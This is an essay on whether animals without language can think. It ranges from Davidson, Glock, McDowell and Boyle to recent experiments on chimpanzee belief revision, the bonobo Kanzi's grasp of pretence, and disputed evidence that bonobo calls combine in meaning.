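The bottom row is the weakest part of this criticism. A supermarket self-checkout compares the weight in the bagging area with the expected weight and stops if they differ, but nobody thinks it has discovered a mistake in its own beliefs. Roskies requires little more of the infant, who only has to compare an image of two toys with the scene in front of it and give priority to the scene. Davidson could say that the infant registers a mismatch but is not surprised in his sense. But he offered surprise as a sign of belief that we could look for in creatures without language. If nothing they do can count as surprise, he has only assumed that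 they have no beliefs.

### Simple thoughts

Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, calls Davidson's position *lingualism* and contrasts it with *mentalism*, the view that animal thoughts differ from ours only in degree, because animals perceive different things. He defends an intermediate position, that animals can have simple thoughts. An example from Ludwig Wittgenstein shows roughly where the limit lies. A dog can believe that its master is at the door, but it is hard to see how it could believe that its master will come the day after tomorrow, because nothing a dog does could express that belief.

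Glock rejects Davidson's claim that belief requires the concept of belief, but finds his other points instructive. When we say that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree, we use words with many connections to other words, and the dog's behaviour reflects only a few of these. We therefore always attribute somewhat too much to the dog. Darwin's answer to Müller, that a dog sees a distant animal as *a dog*, has the same fault, though it may still be the best description we have.

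Glock (2020), in *Determinacy of content*, admits that nobody has rebutted an objection from Davidson and the philosopher Stephen Stich. They argue that attributing a belief to an animal is empty unless something makes it true that the animal believes one specific thing and not another, and that nothing does so in a creature without language. The same problem arose with the frog and the fly, but a dog's behaviour settles more than a frog's. If a dog barks at an oak that a cat has climbed, we could find out whether it is after the cat or just likes barking at oaks by letting it see the cat leave. We could not find out whether it thinks of the tree as an oak or as the oldest tree in sight, presumably because it does neither. A map too small to show houses can still show correctly where a town is, and a dog's belief might be similarly coarse.

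Couto (2022) reads Davidson more charitably, as claiming only that we can never confirm that creatures without language think, not that they don't. That claim is easier to defend, and it concerns the limits of our evidence rather than the minds of animals. But Davidson gave at least ten talks titled "Why Animals Can't Think". He later called the title tendentious, but he also wrote that dogs do not have beliefs, so he seems to have held the stronger view.

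### People who have lost their language

Some people lose most of their language after brain damage, a condition called aphasia. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues reported on three men with severe aphasia who had trouble telling "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man". They could still do subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and solve sums that required working out the brackets first. In an earlier study by Varley and Michael Siegal, a man who could hardly use or understand grammar passed tests about other people's false beliefs and reasoned well about causes.

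So an adult can reason without putting the reasoning into sentences. This is compatible with Davidson's view. He claimed that a creature without language cannot have thoughts at all, not that each thought depends on a sentence that expresses it, and these men had spoken normally for decades before they fell ill. They also still understood some words. Their abilities count against the view that reasoning is silent speech, but they do not show whether someone who had never had a language could learn to reason.

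People who learned a language late or in a limited form are more relevant. Deaf children in Nicaragua began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s, when schools first brought large numbers of them together. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested adults from the first group of signers, who had few signs for thinking and knowing. These adults were worse than younger signers at predicting what somebody with a false belief would do. Two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did better. Language evidently helps people understand false beliefs, which supports Davidson's third step on the demanding reading. But the same adults are strong evidence against his second step on that reading, since they held jobs, ran their own lives and obviously had beliefs.

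### What thought is and where it came from

If Davidson was right about dogs, it may seem that thought cannot have evolved. He held that a belief is the belief it is only because of its place among many others, that a creature can't have beliefs without desires, and that it can't act intentionally without both. On this view, these must all appear together, so an ancestor could not have had one belief first, then a desire, and then a second belief.

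Davidson still accepted that physics could, in principle, describe every stage in the emergence of thought. He thought the trouble was our vocabulary, which has words for things without minds and for thinkers, but none for what lies between them, such as a child who knows only a few words. He also thought that triangles like the monkeys' existed before thought did and were part of how it arose.

Lingualists hold that beliefs and intentions require language. As Glock explains in *Animal Minds*, they base this on what it *is* to have a belief or an intention, not on discoveries about animals. We could use such a claim to decide which creatures count as thinkers, but not to explain what produced them. The concepts of price, debt and purchase likewise make sense only together, yet historians can describe how people who exchanged gifts came to use shells as tokens and eventually had money, and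 nobody concludes that money came from outside nature. There may have been no first purchase, just a long period in which it was unclear whether "buying" was the right word.

Davidson can therefore accept the origins claim and the methodological claim, but he denies the continuity claim, at least for thought. The signalling games and teleosemantics might even supply some of the missing vocabulary, since a signal can have a function, and fail to perform it, before anyone has a belief. Davidson would not have called such a signal a thought, but an account of the stages before thought does not require it to be one.

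### The space of reasons

Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher, made a similar claim about knowledge in 1956. He held that when we say someone knows something, we are placing their state in "the logical space of reasons", in which people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically. A thermometer on the stove may indicate heat more reliably than the woman who burnt her hand, but it has no reasons for its reading, only causes. If her son asks how she knows the stove is hot, she can say that the ring is glowing, and if he shows her that the glow is a reflection, she can take back what she said.

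John McDowell applied this idea to perception in *Mind and World* (1994). A shove may explain why a man is lying on the floor, and may excuse him, but it does not justify his lying there. If our senses affected us only in this way, they could cause our beliefs without ever giving us a reason for them. McDowell concluded that human perception already involves concepts. The woman sees *that the ring is glowing*, and she can use that as a reason. He thought that animals are sensitive to their surroundings but cannot ask whether a reason is a good one, so they do not experience the world as we do.

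McDowell contrasted the space of reasons with the "realm of law", in which natural scientists explain events by showing that they follow general laws, and he denied that we could translate one into the other. He didn't think this exempted reason from nature, because people become responsive to reasons through an ordinary upbringing, as they acquire manners or a moral character. He called the result "second nature". Upbringing can't be the whole explanation, because the first people who could reason had no reasoning parents to teach them. McDowell accepted that how animals with such capacities evolved is a good question, but he didn't think it was urgent. He was describing what it is to have a reason, and he left it to others to explain how the capacity arose.

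### Can a dog distrust a witness?

When a mouse runs from a burning barn, the fire is a reason for it to run. Many philosophers say that the mouse doesn't respond to the fire *as a reason*, since that would mean recognising that the fire counts in favour of leaving. Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó argued in 2024 that some animals recognise when something counts in favour of an action, and that we can test for this. Niederl and Virányi explain and criticise their proposal in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons* (2026).

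Melis and Monsó's argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of defeater, or reason to give up a belief. Suppose Amy tells you that it is raining. If you look outside and see that it is dry, you have an *overriding* defeater, which is evidence that what she said is false. If you learn instead that Amy is often wrong about the weather, you have an *undermining* defeater, which gives you less reason to trust her report but isn't evidence that it is dry. Melis and Monsó argue that a creature can respond to an undermining defeater only by evaluating its evidence, so an animal that responds to one is thinking about reasons.

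Melis and Monsó cite an experiment on dogs by Akiko Takaoka and colleagues (2015). A person first pointed reliably to whichever of two containers held food, then sometimes pointed to the empty one, and then was reliable again. In this last phase, the dogs tended not to follow the person's pointing, but they did follow a newcomer's. Melis and Monsó suggest that the dogs were guided by a thought like "that person is unreliable, but this one isn't".

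Niederl and Virányi offer a simpler explanation. Each time a dog followed the pointing and found nothing, its association between that person and food could have weakened. The newcomer had never disappointed it. They find the same problem in a study of chimpanzees that had to choose between a large and a small grape behind lenses that reversed their apparent sizes. After some disappointments, the chimpanzees began to pick the grape that looked smaller. They may have understood that it only seemed smaller, or they may have learned to avoid whichever grape looked bigger in the boxes. Niederl and Virányi extend their objection to a 2025 study of how chimpanzees revise their beliefs, and they call the general difficulty the *Acquisition Problem*. An animal that a source repeatedly lets down could learn that the source is unreliable, or it could learn a simple rule, and we cannot tell from its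 later choices which it learned.

One way around this would be to let an animal watch somebody else being let down. Niederl and Virányi prefer another test, with two tunnels that lead to food, one transparent and the other opaque. This difference gives the animal a reason to choose the opaque tunnel only when a competitor is watching. The competitor's presence is therefore a *higher-order reason*, one that changes what another fact counts for. The animal would learn about the food, the tunnels and the competitor in separate sessions. If it chose the opaque tunnel the first time all three came together, no earlier reward could have taught it that choice.

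This would be an improvement, although an inherited tendency to stay out of a rival's sight might produce the same choice. People could also still disagree about what the result meant. Niederl and Virányi count an animal as recognising a reason if it is competently drawn to do what the reason favours. The philosopher Maria Alvarez, whose doubts they are answering, requires some capacity to think about what is good or justified. She could accept that a dog chose the tunnel for a sensible reason and still deny that the dog recognised it as a reason.

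### Rider and horse

According to the *additive view* of rationality, our ancestors kept the perceptions and desires of other apes and gained the ability to reflect on reasons as an extra. This view is attractive if animals perceive and want things but cannot reflect on reasons. Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, says its supporters first explain perception and desire without mentioning reasons, then add a separate capacity that monitors and regulates them. He argues that this leads to two problems much like those Descartes faced when he joined a soul to a body.

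The Interaction Problem is to explain how reason could affect perception and desire in the right way if they are complete without it. Suppose a man sees a cake and wants a slice. On the additive view, his desire is of the same kind as a dog's, and his reason can restrain it or leave it unchecked. But suppose he wants a slice because it is his daughter's birthday and they always share one. When he learns that the cake is for someone else's party, he no longer wants a slice, so he has no craving to restrain. His reason for wanting the cake seems to be part of the desire itself.

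Boyle raises the Unity Problem for the view that a person's reason merely oversees an animal that perceives and desires. A rider says of a thirsty horse that *it* is thirsty. Boyle asks what, on this view, entitles a person to say "I am hungry" rather than "it is hungry".

Boyle instead favours a *transformative view*, on which having reason makes human perception and desire different in kind from an animal's. For humans, reason is then "their distinctive manner of having powers" rather than one more power.

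An additive theorist has a fairly good answer to the first problem. We can describe a dog's sense of smell without mentioning its hunger, yet the smell of meat changes what the dog wants to do. Separate capacities can affect each other deeply if they evolved to work together. This also partly answers the second problem, since a dog's sense of smell and its hunger belong to a single animal by guiding the same body. But Boyle asks what entitles a thinker to call the hunger *mine*, and a shared body may not be enough. The transformative view does not obviously explain this either. If we say that human hunger is rational from the start, we assert that hunger and reason belong together without explaining why.

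McLear (2022), in *Rationality*, argues that we don't have to choose between these two views. He finds three claims in the transformative view: that reason is not simply added to our animal capacities, that we cannot say what those capacities are in a human without mentioning reason, and that reason affects when they operate and what they represent. McLear accepts the first and third claims but not the second. A crystal glass in bubble wrap will survive a knock that would otherwise shatter it, though the glass is just as fragile as before. In the same way, reason could change how human sight works while leaving it the same capacity that a dog has. The comparison is imperfect because bubble wrap stays outside the glass, while Boyle denies that reason is outside perception.

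McLear mainly argues that Immanuel Kant, whom many defenders of the transformative view claim as an ally, held something like this moderate position. According to notes from Kant's lectures, animals have direct sensory awareness of particular things but not concepts. Kant also ranked the degrees of cognition on a single scale, with animals at the lower levels, and often described a conflict between our animal nature and our humanity. That conflict would be an odd thing to emphasize if he thought reason had already transformed our animal nature. On McLear's reading, reason makes a difference by letting a creature control its attention.

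James Conant, who defends the stronger view, allows that an animal's sense organs might be physiologically indistinguishable from ours in countless respects, even though its seeing has an utterly different form. If so, a biologist could examine eyes and nerves indefinitely without finding evidence for or against the difference. This makes the view hard to test, but also compatible with a biologist's account of how eyes evolved. In a 1772 treatise, the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder had already given a purely secular explanation of how language began while insisting that humans differ from animals in kind. He held, in effect, that this difference evolved, though he wrote before anyone had a theory of evolution by natural selection.

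Dave Ward tries to connect the transformative view with research on *embodied cognition*, which treats minds as depending on how the body interacts with its surroundings. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition* he argues that this research tends towards an additive view, in which reasoning is a separate capacity added to skilled movement. His objection to that view is understandable, because reasoning can shape bodily skill. An experienced cook uses a bodily skill when she turns down the heat as the onions start to brown, but years of asking why dishes went wrong have shaped that skill. Lyon and Keijzer's basic behaviour, in which movement and sensation guide each other, could be the starting point for such a skill without fully describing it.

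None of the views so far requires reason to lack natural causes, but transformative theories, as Hegarty (2025) describes them in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of ‘Creeping Rationalism’*, might. They claim that the natural sciences cannot completely explain human rational capacities. They count a capacity as rational if we can ask someone "Why?" about its exercise and expect their reason as an answer. If we ask a woman why she is breathing so slowly, for example, she may say that she is trying to calm down. Breathing would then seem to be a rational capacity that physiologists could never completely explain. Hegarty warns that rationality could extend even to processes within parts of a person. He considers several ways to prevent this and concludes that the promising ones are either circular or inconsistent with the theory's main commitments.

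How serious this is depends on what "completely explain" means. Anscombe's reply to Lewis implies that a physiologist can list every cause of slow breathing without settling whether calming down was a good idea. If a transformative theorist means only this, the theory is compatible with the methodological claim. If the theorist means that some step in the woman's breathing or reasoning has no natural cause, the theory exempts reason, and we should expect physiologists to find a gap at that step. Boyle's two problems give us no grounds to expect such a gap, because they concern how to describe a creature that reasons, not what moves its muscles.

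## What have experiments shown about reasoning, pretence and combined calls in apes?

To explain the origins of human reason, we need to know what apes can do, whether reason was added to an ape's mind or changed that mind throughout. Between April 2025 and February 2026, *Science* published three studies of chimpanzees and bonobos, our closest living relatives. They reported that chimpanzees give up a belief when the evidence for it is undermined, that a bonobo could follow a game of make-believe, and that wild bonobos combine calls so that one changes the meaning of the other. The chimpanzee result is the strongest of the three, while the result about calls has serious statistical problems.

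### Crumbs, rattles and a glimpse of apple

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. In the basic version, an experimenter hid food in one of two boxes and gave a chimpanzee a clue about which box held it. The chimpanzee chose a box, received a clue that favoured the other box, and chose again. According to IFLScience's *Chimps can revise beliefs when confronted with conflicting evidence*, the researchers ranked seeing the food as the strongest clue, hearing it in the box as weaker, and traces of food nearby as the weakest.

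The researchers compared the animals' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. To illustrate how such a model might work, suppose that each box is equally likely to hold the food at the start. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that crumbs are three times as likely to lie beside the right box as beside the wrong one, and a glimpse of apple is twenty times as likely in the right box. Each clue multiplies the odds in favour of its box by three or twenty. If a chimpanzee glimpses apple in box A and then finds crumbs beside box B, the odds are 20 to 3 in favour of A, a probability of about 87%, so it should stay with A. If it finds the crumbs beside A first and then glimpses apple in B, the odds are 20 to 3 in favour of B, so it should switch.

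The chimpanzees behaved roughly like this. In the first two experiments, 15 animals switched more often when the weaker clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of a talk on the research, gives the results as χ² = 14.03 and χ² = 20.52, with p < .001 for each. χ² measures how far the results depart from what we would expect if the order of the clues made no difference, and values above 3.84 are significant here by the usual standard.

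The order of the clues would have made no difference to an animal that always kept to its first choice, or to one that always switched to follow the latest clue. Popular Science's *Chimpanzees shock biologists with rational thinking* reports that the researchers also used computer models to check that the chimpanzees were not just favouring the latest evidence. But a chimpanzee could still get the same results by a simpler rule, without weighing the clues, if it went wherever the best single clue pointed and preferred sight to sound and sound to crumbs.

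Two further experiments provide some evidence against that idea. In one, the researchers added a third box with no clue about it. They then took away the box with the strong clue, and the chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over the one with none. So the chimpanzees had not forgotten or dismissed the weak clue once they had a better one, although an animal that ranked clues in a fixed order could also pass this test.

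The other experiment tested whether chimpanzees merely count clues. An experimenter either rattled a box a second time, which added no new information, or dropped a second piece of food into it. The chimpanzees changed their minds significantly more often after the second piece of food, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. Counting clues would not produce this difference. However, some chimpanzees may have switched because they expected more food, not because they were surer of finding any.

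### When a stone explains the rattle

The remaining experiment used *undermining* evidence, which Melis and Monsó proposed as a test of whether an animal thinks about reasons. In the visual version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like apple through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. The picture explained why the chimpanzee had seemed to see food in that box, without showing that the food was in the other one. In the sound version, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter then showed it a stone from the box.

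The picture removes the factor of twenty from the invented odds. The odds are then even again if no clue favours the other box, but crumbs beside that box make it the better choice.

Control trials revealed a fully transparent screen instead of the picture, or a leaf instead of the stone. The 22 chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch after the picture or the stone than after the clear screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < .001). *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports no sign that the effect differed between sight and sound (χ² = 0.11, p = .743). The controls show that the chimpanzees did not switch merely because somebody had revealed something new. If they had lost interest in a box whenever they saw something inedible there, they should also have reacted to the leaf as they did to the stone. But a leaf would hardly make that rattle, so food was still the best explanation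 of the noise.

Across the five experiments, the chimpanzees made the rational choice two to three times as often as the other one, according to IFLScience. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that nobody on the team had really expected the animals to pass the test with the picture and the stone.

### Thinking about evidence or thinking about boxes

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent evidence explicitly and evaluate it *metacognitively*, by thinking about their own thinking. In *Chimpanzees are natural scientists*, a commentary published alongside the study in *Science*, Hare (2025) says that humans and chimpanzees share the potential to revise their beliefs rationally. The results clearly support a shared ability to respond to evidence, but their support for metacognition is less clear.

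A chimpanzee might respond to undermining evidence by thinking only about the box and its contents. It hears a rattle and supposes that food made it. Then it sees a stone, which would make the same noise, so it no longer has any reason to expect food. This would be impressive causal reasoning, but about stones and noises rather than the chimpanzee's own beliefs or the quality of its evidence. If an animal can respond this way, the test does not show what Melis and Monsó wanted it to show.

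*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* sets out two views of what apes monitor. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks that they can monitor their own beliefs and adjust them in light of new information. Peter Carruthers and David Williams think that they monitor feelings such as uncertainty and effort. On the second view, the stone might make a chimpanzee feel unsure, which might lead it to try the other box. We would still need to explain why a stone causes uncertainty when a leaf does not, and that explanation would probably have to include the reasoning about what can rattle.

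Earlier experiments are of limited help in showing whether apes examine their own beliefs. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* notes that apes will stop and look inside two containers before choosing between them, so they seem to detect that they don't know where the food is. But noticing that you have no belief is different from examining one you have. For example, if you think it is sunny and your dog comes in soaking wet, you may examine that belief by going to the window to check your reason for it.

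The chimpanzees may also have learned a rule during the study, such as "avoid the box with the stone", a possibility that worries Niederl and Virányi. Both pictures and stones worked, which makes one narrow rule less likely, but the animals could have learned two. An experiment with dogs, pigs and two-year-old children shows why it helps to change the cue. According to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, one person always indicated the screen with the reward, while another was right only half the time. Both people then began to indicate the screens with a new action. Neither the animals nor the children became less willing to follow the unreliable person, so they had apparently not concluded that this person was unreliable in general. A similar test for chimpanzees would use a kind of undermining evidence that they had never encountered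 and count only the first trial.

The talk summary also describes an experiment in which a chimpanzee chose a box, with or without evidence, and a competitor then chose the other one. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had received evidence, but not what it was. The 22 chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had strong evidence than when only they had it (z = 2.02, p = .043). The result is barely significant, so the experiment needs repeating. If the result holds up, it will be harder to explain by a rule about stones. It will also look a little like the kind of disagreement from which, Davidson thought, only speakers could learn that they were wrong.

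Engelmann and his colleagues suspect that human reasoning is special mainly because it is social. People can weigh evidence together and consult the writings of thinkers who died thousands of years ago, whereas a chimpanzee that discovers a stone in a box cannot leave a record of it for other chimpanzees.

### Juice that was not there

Kanzi was a bonobo who had used *lexigrams*, printed symbols that stand for words, for about four decades and understood a good deal of spoken English. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* explains that he had learned the symbols, including abstract ones such as "good", from everyday dealings with his caregivers, not formal training. When the psychologist Amalia Bastos met him in 2023, he pointed to her and another scientist and then to the symbols for "chase" and "tickle". The two scientists pretended to chase and tickle each other, which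 Kanzi seemed to enjoy, and Bastos began to wonder whether he understood pretence.

Anecdotal reports of apes pretending include young chimpanzees cradling sticks like babies and a captive bonobo "picking" and "eating" blueberries from a photograph. But the bonobo might have taken the photograph for real fruit. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi*, tested for pretence with an imaginary tea party, a method psychologists had used with children in the 1980s.

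Kanzi first learned to point to whichever of two transparent bottles held juice. He chose correctly in all 18 training trials and received juice each time. In the test, an experimenter put two empty transparent cups on a table, pretended to pour juice into both from an empty jug, and then pretended to pour the juice from one cup back into the jug. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the other cup 68% of the time, according to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*. Bastos told Science Friday (2026) that the experimenter only said "OK, Kanzi" after every choice, so neither juice nor praise could have taught him the right answer during the test.

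An ape that guessed would score 68% or more over fifty trials less than once in a hundred attempts, though the same score over ten trials would mean little. Kanzi was right about 99% of the time in trials with a reward that the researchers mixed in with the pretend ones, as ScienceBlog's *The bonobo who can pretend* reports, so he wasn't tired or confused about what the question meant. The gap between 68% and 99% could mean that imaginary juice is hard to keep track of, or that he followed the pretence on some trials and guessed on others.

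To check whether Kanzi thought that the cup held real juice, the researchers put out a cup of juice and an empty cup, and pretended to fill the empty one. Asked which he wanted, he chose the real juice 77.8% of the time. If he had believed that both cups contained juice, he should have chosen each about equally often. In another experiment, with an imaginary grape, he was right in 68.9% of trials, so his success did not depend on cups and pouring.

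Daniel Povinelli, a biologist who has long been sceptical about such claims, suggested another explanation in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*. Kanzi might have noticed only that the experimenter had left one cup alone. Bastos and Krupenye had considered the reverse possibility, that he was drawn to whatever the experimenter had handled. He would then have chosen the emptied cup, but he usually didn't. That result does not rule out a preference for the cup the experimenter had handled less.

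Juan Carlos Gómez, a psychologist who praised the experiment in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), proposed that Kanzi might have worked by elimination. Kanzi had learned to point to containers with something in them. Faced with two cups that looked empty, he might have avoided the one somebody had turned over, in case the other held something he couldn't see. The control with real juice doesn't exclude this, because an ape that thinks there might be a drop in one cup will still prefer a cup that is visibly full.

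A third cup could help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter would pretend to fill the left and middle cups, then pretend to empty the left one, and never touch the right one.

| What Kanzi is doing | Which cup he should choose |
|---|---|
| Following the pretence | Middle |
| Choosing the cup that nobody has touched | Right |
| Avoiding the cup that somebody has emptied | Middle or right, equally often |
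| Choosing the cup that somebody touched last | Left |

*Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* reports a similar precaution in a study of how Kanzi kept track of real people who were out of sight. The researchers used three barriers instead of two so that he couldn't succeed by exclusion. Kanzi died in March 2025, so nobody can try this design with him and imaginary juice, but it would work with other apes.

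Even if Kanzi did follow the pretence, he only joined in a game that humans had set up. Paul Harris, a psychologist at Harvard, told Live Science that it would be a big leap to compare Kanzi with two-year-olds, who routinely produce pretence of their own, such as drinking from empty cups. Tomasello told PBS's *Can apes play pretend?* that he would need to see Kanzi pretend to pour something himself to be convinced. This seems a fair demand, although even understanding a pretence requires keeping an imagined state of affairs apart from the real one. Bastos and Krupenye claim to have found this ability, which psychologists call *secondary representation*.

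They also suggest it probably dates back six to nine million years, to the common ancestor of humans and other apes. One bonobo is weak evidence for that. Miquel Llorente, a psychologist at the University of Girona, compares Kanzi to a human genius, who shows what a species can achieve rather than what its average member does. Kanzi's forty years with symbols may have developed an ability that wild bonobos have but seldom use, or given him one they lack. His training also makes him a poor test of whether thought needs language, since a defender of Davidson could say that Kanzi had learned some language.

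### Does a peep change a whistle?

In the third study, *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) looked for *compositionality* in the calls of bonobos that had no such training. A phrase is compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. In *trivial* compositionality, the meanings just add up. A blond dancer is blond and is a dancer, so if she is also a doctor, she is a blond doctor. In *nontrivial* compositionality, one part modifies the other. A bad dancer who is also a doctor need not be a bad doctor.

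Mélissa Berthet spent five months recording wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each of about 700 recordings, she noted more than 300 details of the context, such as what the caller was doing, whether another group was nearby, and how the caller and its audience behaved over the next two minutes. The researchers inferred the calls' meanings from these details. As Berthet explained in ScienceAlert, if a caller always sets off after a certain call, that call probably means "I will travel".

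They then mapped the calls, placing those that bonobos use in similar contexts close together. A combination counted as compositional if its two calls differed in meaning and the meaning of the whole differed from both but was still related to them. Four combinations met these criteria, and in three of them one call seemed to modify the other. For example, bonobos make a high hoot to get the attention of others far away and a low hoot when they are excited. According to Zimmer (2025), Berthet suggests that the two together mean something like "Pay attention to me because I am in distress". In tense social situations, bonobos use another pair, a peep ("I would like to…") followed by a whistle ("let's stay together").

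The method is fast but indirect. Simon Townsend's group had previously spent two years studying one pair of chimpanzee calls, an alarm call followed by a bark that summons others. They pulled a fake snake across a trail and found that chimpanzees often responded with the pair. When they played the pair through a loudspeaker, chimpanzees looked towards it for almost a minute, but for only a few seconds when they heard either call alone. The bonobo study did not test how listeners understood the calls. Klaus Zuberbühler, who studies the origins of language, told Science Media Centre Spain that researchers will eventually have to test their dictionary of call meanings on the bonobos themselves.

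Linguists also doubted whether the bonobos combine meanings at all. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggested to Scientific American that the pairs might be more like idioms. A person can learn that "break a leg" means "good luck" without working it out from "break" and "leg". Berthet's group thinks this unlikely, because the pairs' meanings are related to those of their parts. But Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, points out that a pair could have begun as two separate calls that bonobos often made in the same situation, and then become a single call with its own fixed meaning. That meaning would still be related to the meanings of the two original calls, even though no listener combined them.

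Klinedinst thinks the best evidence of a rule is that people understand phrases they have never heard. Anyone who knows "bad dancer" and "mopper" will understand "bad mopper" at once. The bonobo study identifies no general rule that covers its four combinations, so we can't predict what a new pair would mean.

An experiment with birds comes closer to a test of this kind. Japanese tits combine an alert call with a recruiting call to bring others to mob a predator. Researchers replaced the recruiting call with that of another species, the willow tit, and the birds responded in much the same way. They may have worked out the new combination, or have an inborn response to calls that sound like this. Klinedinst suggests testing Japanese tits that have never lived near willow tits, which should not respond if they need to learn the foreign call first.

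Thom Scott-Phillips, a cognitive scientist, objected that even bacteria, which signal with combinations of molecules, seem to meet most of the study's criteria. This suggests that the criteria are too weak to pick out what is distinctive about human language, though it does not show that the bonobos' combinations are unimportant. In Skyrms's game with two senders, selection alone could produce a receiver that combined their signals, so we should expect simple combinations to be common. Johan Bolhuis, a neurobiologist, similarly told Zimmer that joining two calls is not enough for language, in which rules of syntax build words into phrases and phrases into larger units. Townsend replied that pairing calls could have been a first step.

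The most damaging criticism is statistical. Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, point out that the 19 kinds of combination in the data had only 5 to 18 examples each. They replaced all the contextual details with random ones, so that no call had any real connection with its context, and ran the main steps of the original analysis on 10,000 of these randomised datasets. The analysis should have found a spurious pattern in about 5% of them, but it found one in 34.5%. When they kept the gaps in the original records, the figure rose to 84.3%.

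Wartel and colleagues then ran another test on the real data, shuffling the call names among the recordings 10,000 times. Each time, they made a new map and measured how much of the variation in context lay between different types of call. About 26% of the shuffled sets separated the calls at least as well as the real one (p = 0.2597). They conclude that the study provides no statistically significant evidence of compositionality.

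This test is broader than the original study because it looks for any overall difference in how bonobos use their calls. Treating a negative result as proof of no difference would imply that peeps and whistles have the same use. More likely, hundreds of details, many of them irrelevant, hid whatever differences there are. This still leaves the original finding unsupported, because a map must reliably separate the calls before it can show how their meanings combine. The experiments on the chimpanzees' snake call did not use this method, so their results still stand.

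### What errors can reveal

Different mental processes can lead to the same correct choice, so better statistics would not settle the disputes about Kanzi and the chimpanzees. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues call this a many-to-one problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. They propose looking for more evidence instead of following Morgan's canon and preferring the lower faculty. Most experiments are "success tests" of whether an animal can solve a problem. In *signature testing*, researchers look for the errors, biases and limits typical of one process.

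For example, people who glance at two clouds of dots can easily tell 10 from 20 but often confuse 19 with 20. If they count carefully, they have little trouble with either pair. A person who says that 20 is more than 10 could be estimating or counting, but frequent mistakes with 19 and 20 suggest estimating. We can look for the same pattern of mistakes in an animal that can't tell us how it reached its answer.

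The philosopher Marta Halina supports this approach in *Animal Minds* and adds that researchers should make more use of neuroscience and biology. In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, Halina argues that a powerful form of learning by association could explain success on the standard tests of causal reasoning. Researchers usually try to rule out association before they credit an animal with reasoning. Halina would rather they consider more possible explanations and compare the mistakes each predicts.

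A chimpanzee that weighs evidence should make more mistakes when two clues are nearly equal in strength than when they are very unequal. One that follows a fixed ranking should do about equally well in both cases, provided it can tell the clues apart. Researchers could also mix the two kinds of undermining evidence. A stone explains a rattle but not a glimpse of apple, so a chimpanzee that weighs evidence and has seen apple should stay with its box when a stone appears, whereas one that has learned to avoid stones should leave even if it has seen apple too.

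People often keep believing something after the evidence for it is gone. If chimpanzees did so in the same circumstances and to a similar degree, that would be better evidence of a shared process than another correct choice would be. It would not be proof, because different processes can sometimes produce the same mistake.

The researchers recorded which box a chimpanzee chose, which cup Kanzi pointed to, and what bonobos were doing when they called, but none of them measured experience. Hanna Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that responding reflectively to reasons means being "really aware why you hold certain beliefs". In that sense, an animal is aware of its reasons if it keeps track of them and can use them. Whether a chimpanzee also feels doubt when it sees the stone is a separate question, because an animal that felt nothing could make the same choices and mistakes.

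Signature tests, which compare the mistakes different species make, more directly test whether humans and other apes inherited their reasoning from a common ancestor. Engelmann and colleagues are repeating their experiments with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques and human children. If all of them pass, the ability may be very old, or it may have evolved more than once. Similar mistakes across species would strengthen the case for a common origin.

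## If human minds do differ in kind, does the natural explanation fail?

Tests on apes might also reveal something that only humans can do. Many people assume that this would rule out a natural explanation of the mind. In *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin’s-Mistake Debate*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues attribute this assumption to Darwin himself. On their reading, he claims in *The Descent of Man* that if the mental powers of animals are discontinuous with ours, the human mind is not a product of mutation and natural selection. He also claims that these powers are in fact continuous.

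Someone who believes that human minds differ in kind, and that the natural explanation fails if they do, must look elsewhere for the origin of the mind, as Wallace did. In 1889 he wrote that natural selection could not have developed our intellectual and moral faculties, and that they came from "the unseen universe of Spirit". A writer for the website Mind Matters reasons similarly that if humans resemble animals in biology but not in thinking, some part of the mind is not biological.

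Darwin wrote, more cautiously, that if our mental powers were wholly different in nature from those of animals, we could never have convinced ourselves that they had developed gradually. His remark is about the evidence we would have, and it leaves open the possibility that the powers developed gradually anyway.

### What a gap can mean

Latin changed into French so gradually that each generation understood its parents, yet a French speaker today cannot follow a speech by Cicero without studying Latin. If we had records of only the first and last stages, we would see two distinct languages and could not infer the size of the steps from the difference between them.

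Darwin did want the steps to be small, and *The Re-emergence of "Emergence"* counts at least five places in *The Origin of Species* where he repeated that nature does not make leaps. But that principle concerns how one generation follows another, not which species are alive at the same time. The creatures between us and our last common ancestor with chimpanzees are all extinct, so we would expect a gap among living species even if every step was tiny. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, who make the best-known modern case for a mental gap in *Darwin's mistake* (2008), accept that there would be no discontinuity to speak of if every organism that ever lived were still here. As Evolving Thoughts' *Sudden impact* (2008) puts it, their dispute with Darwin is about the size of the gap, not its origin.

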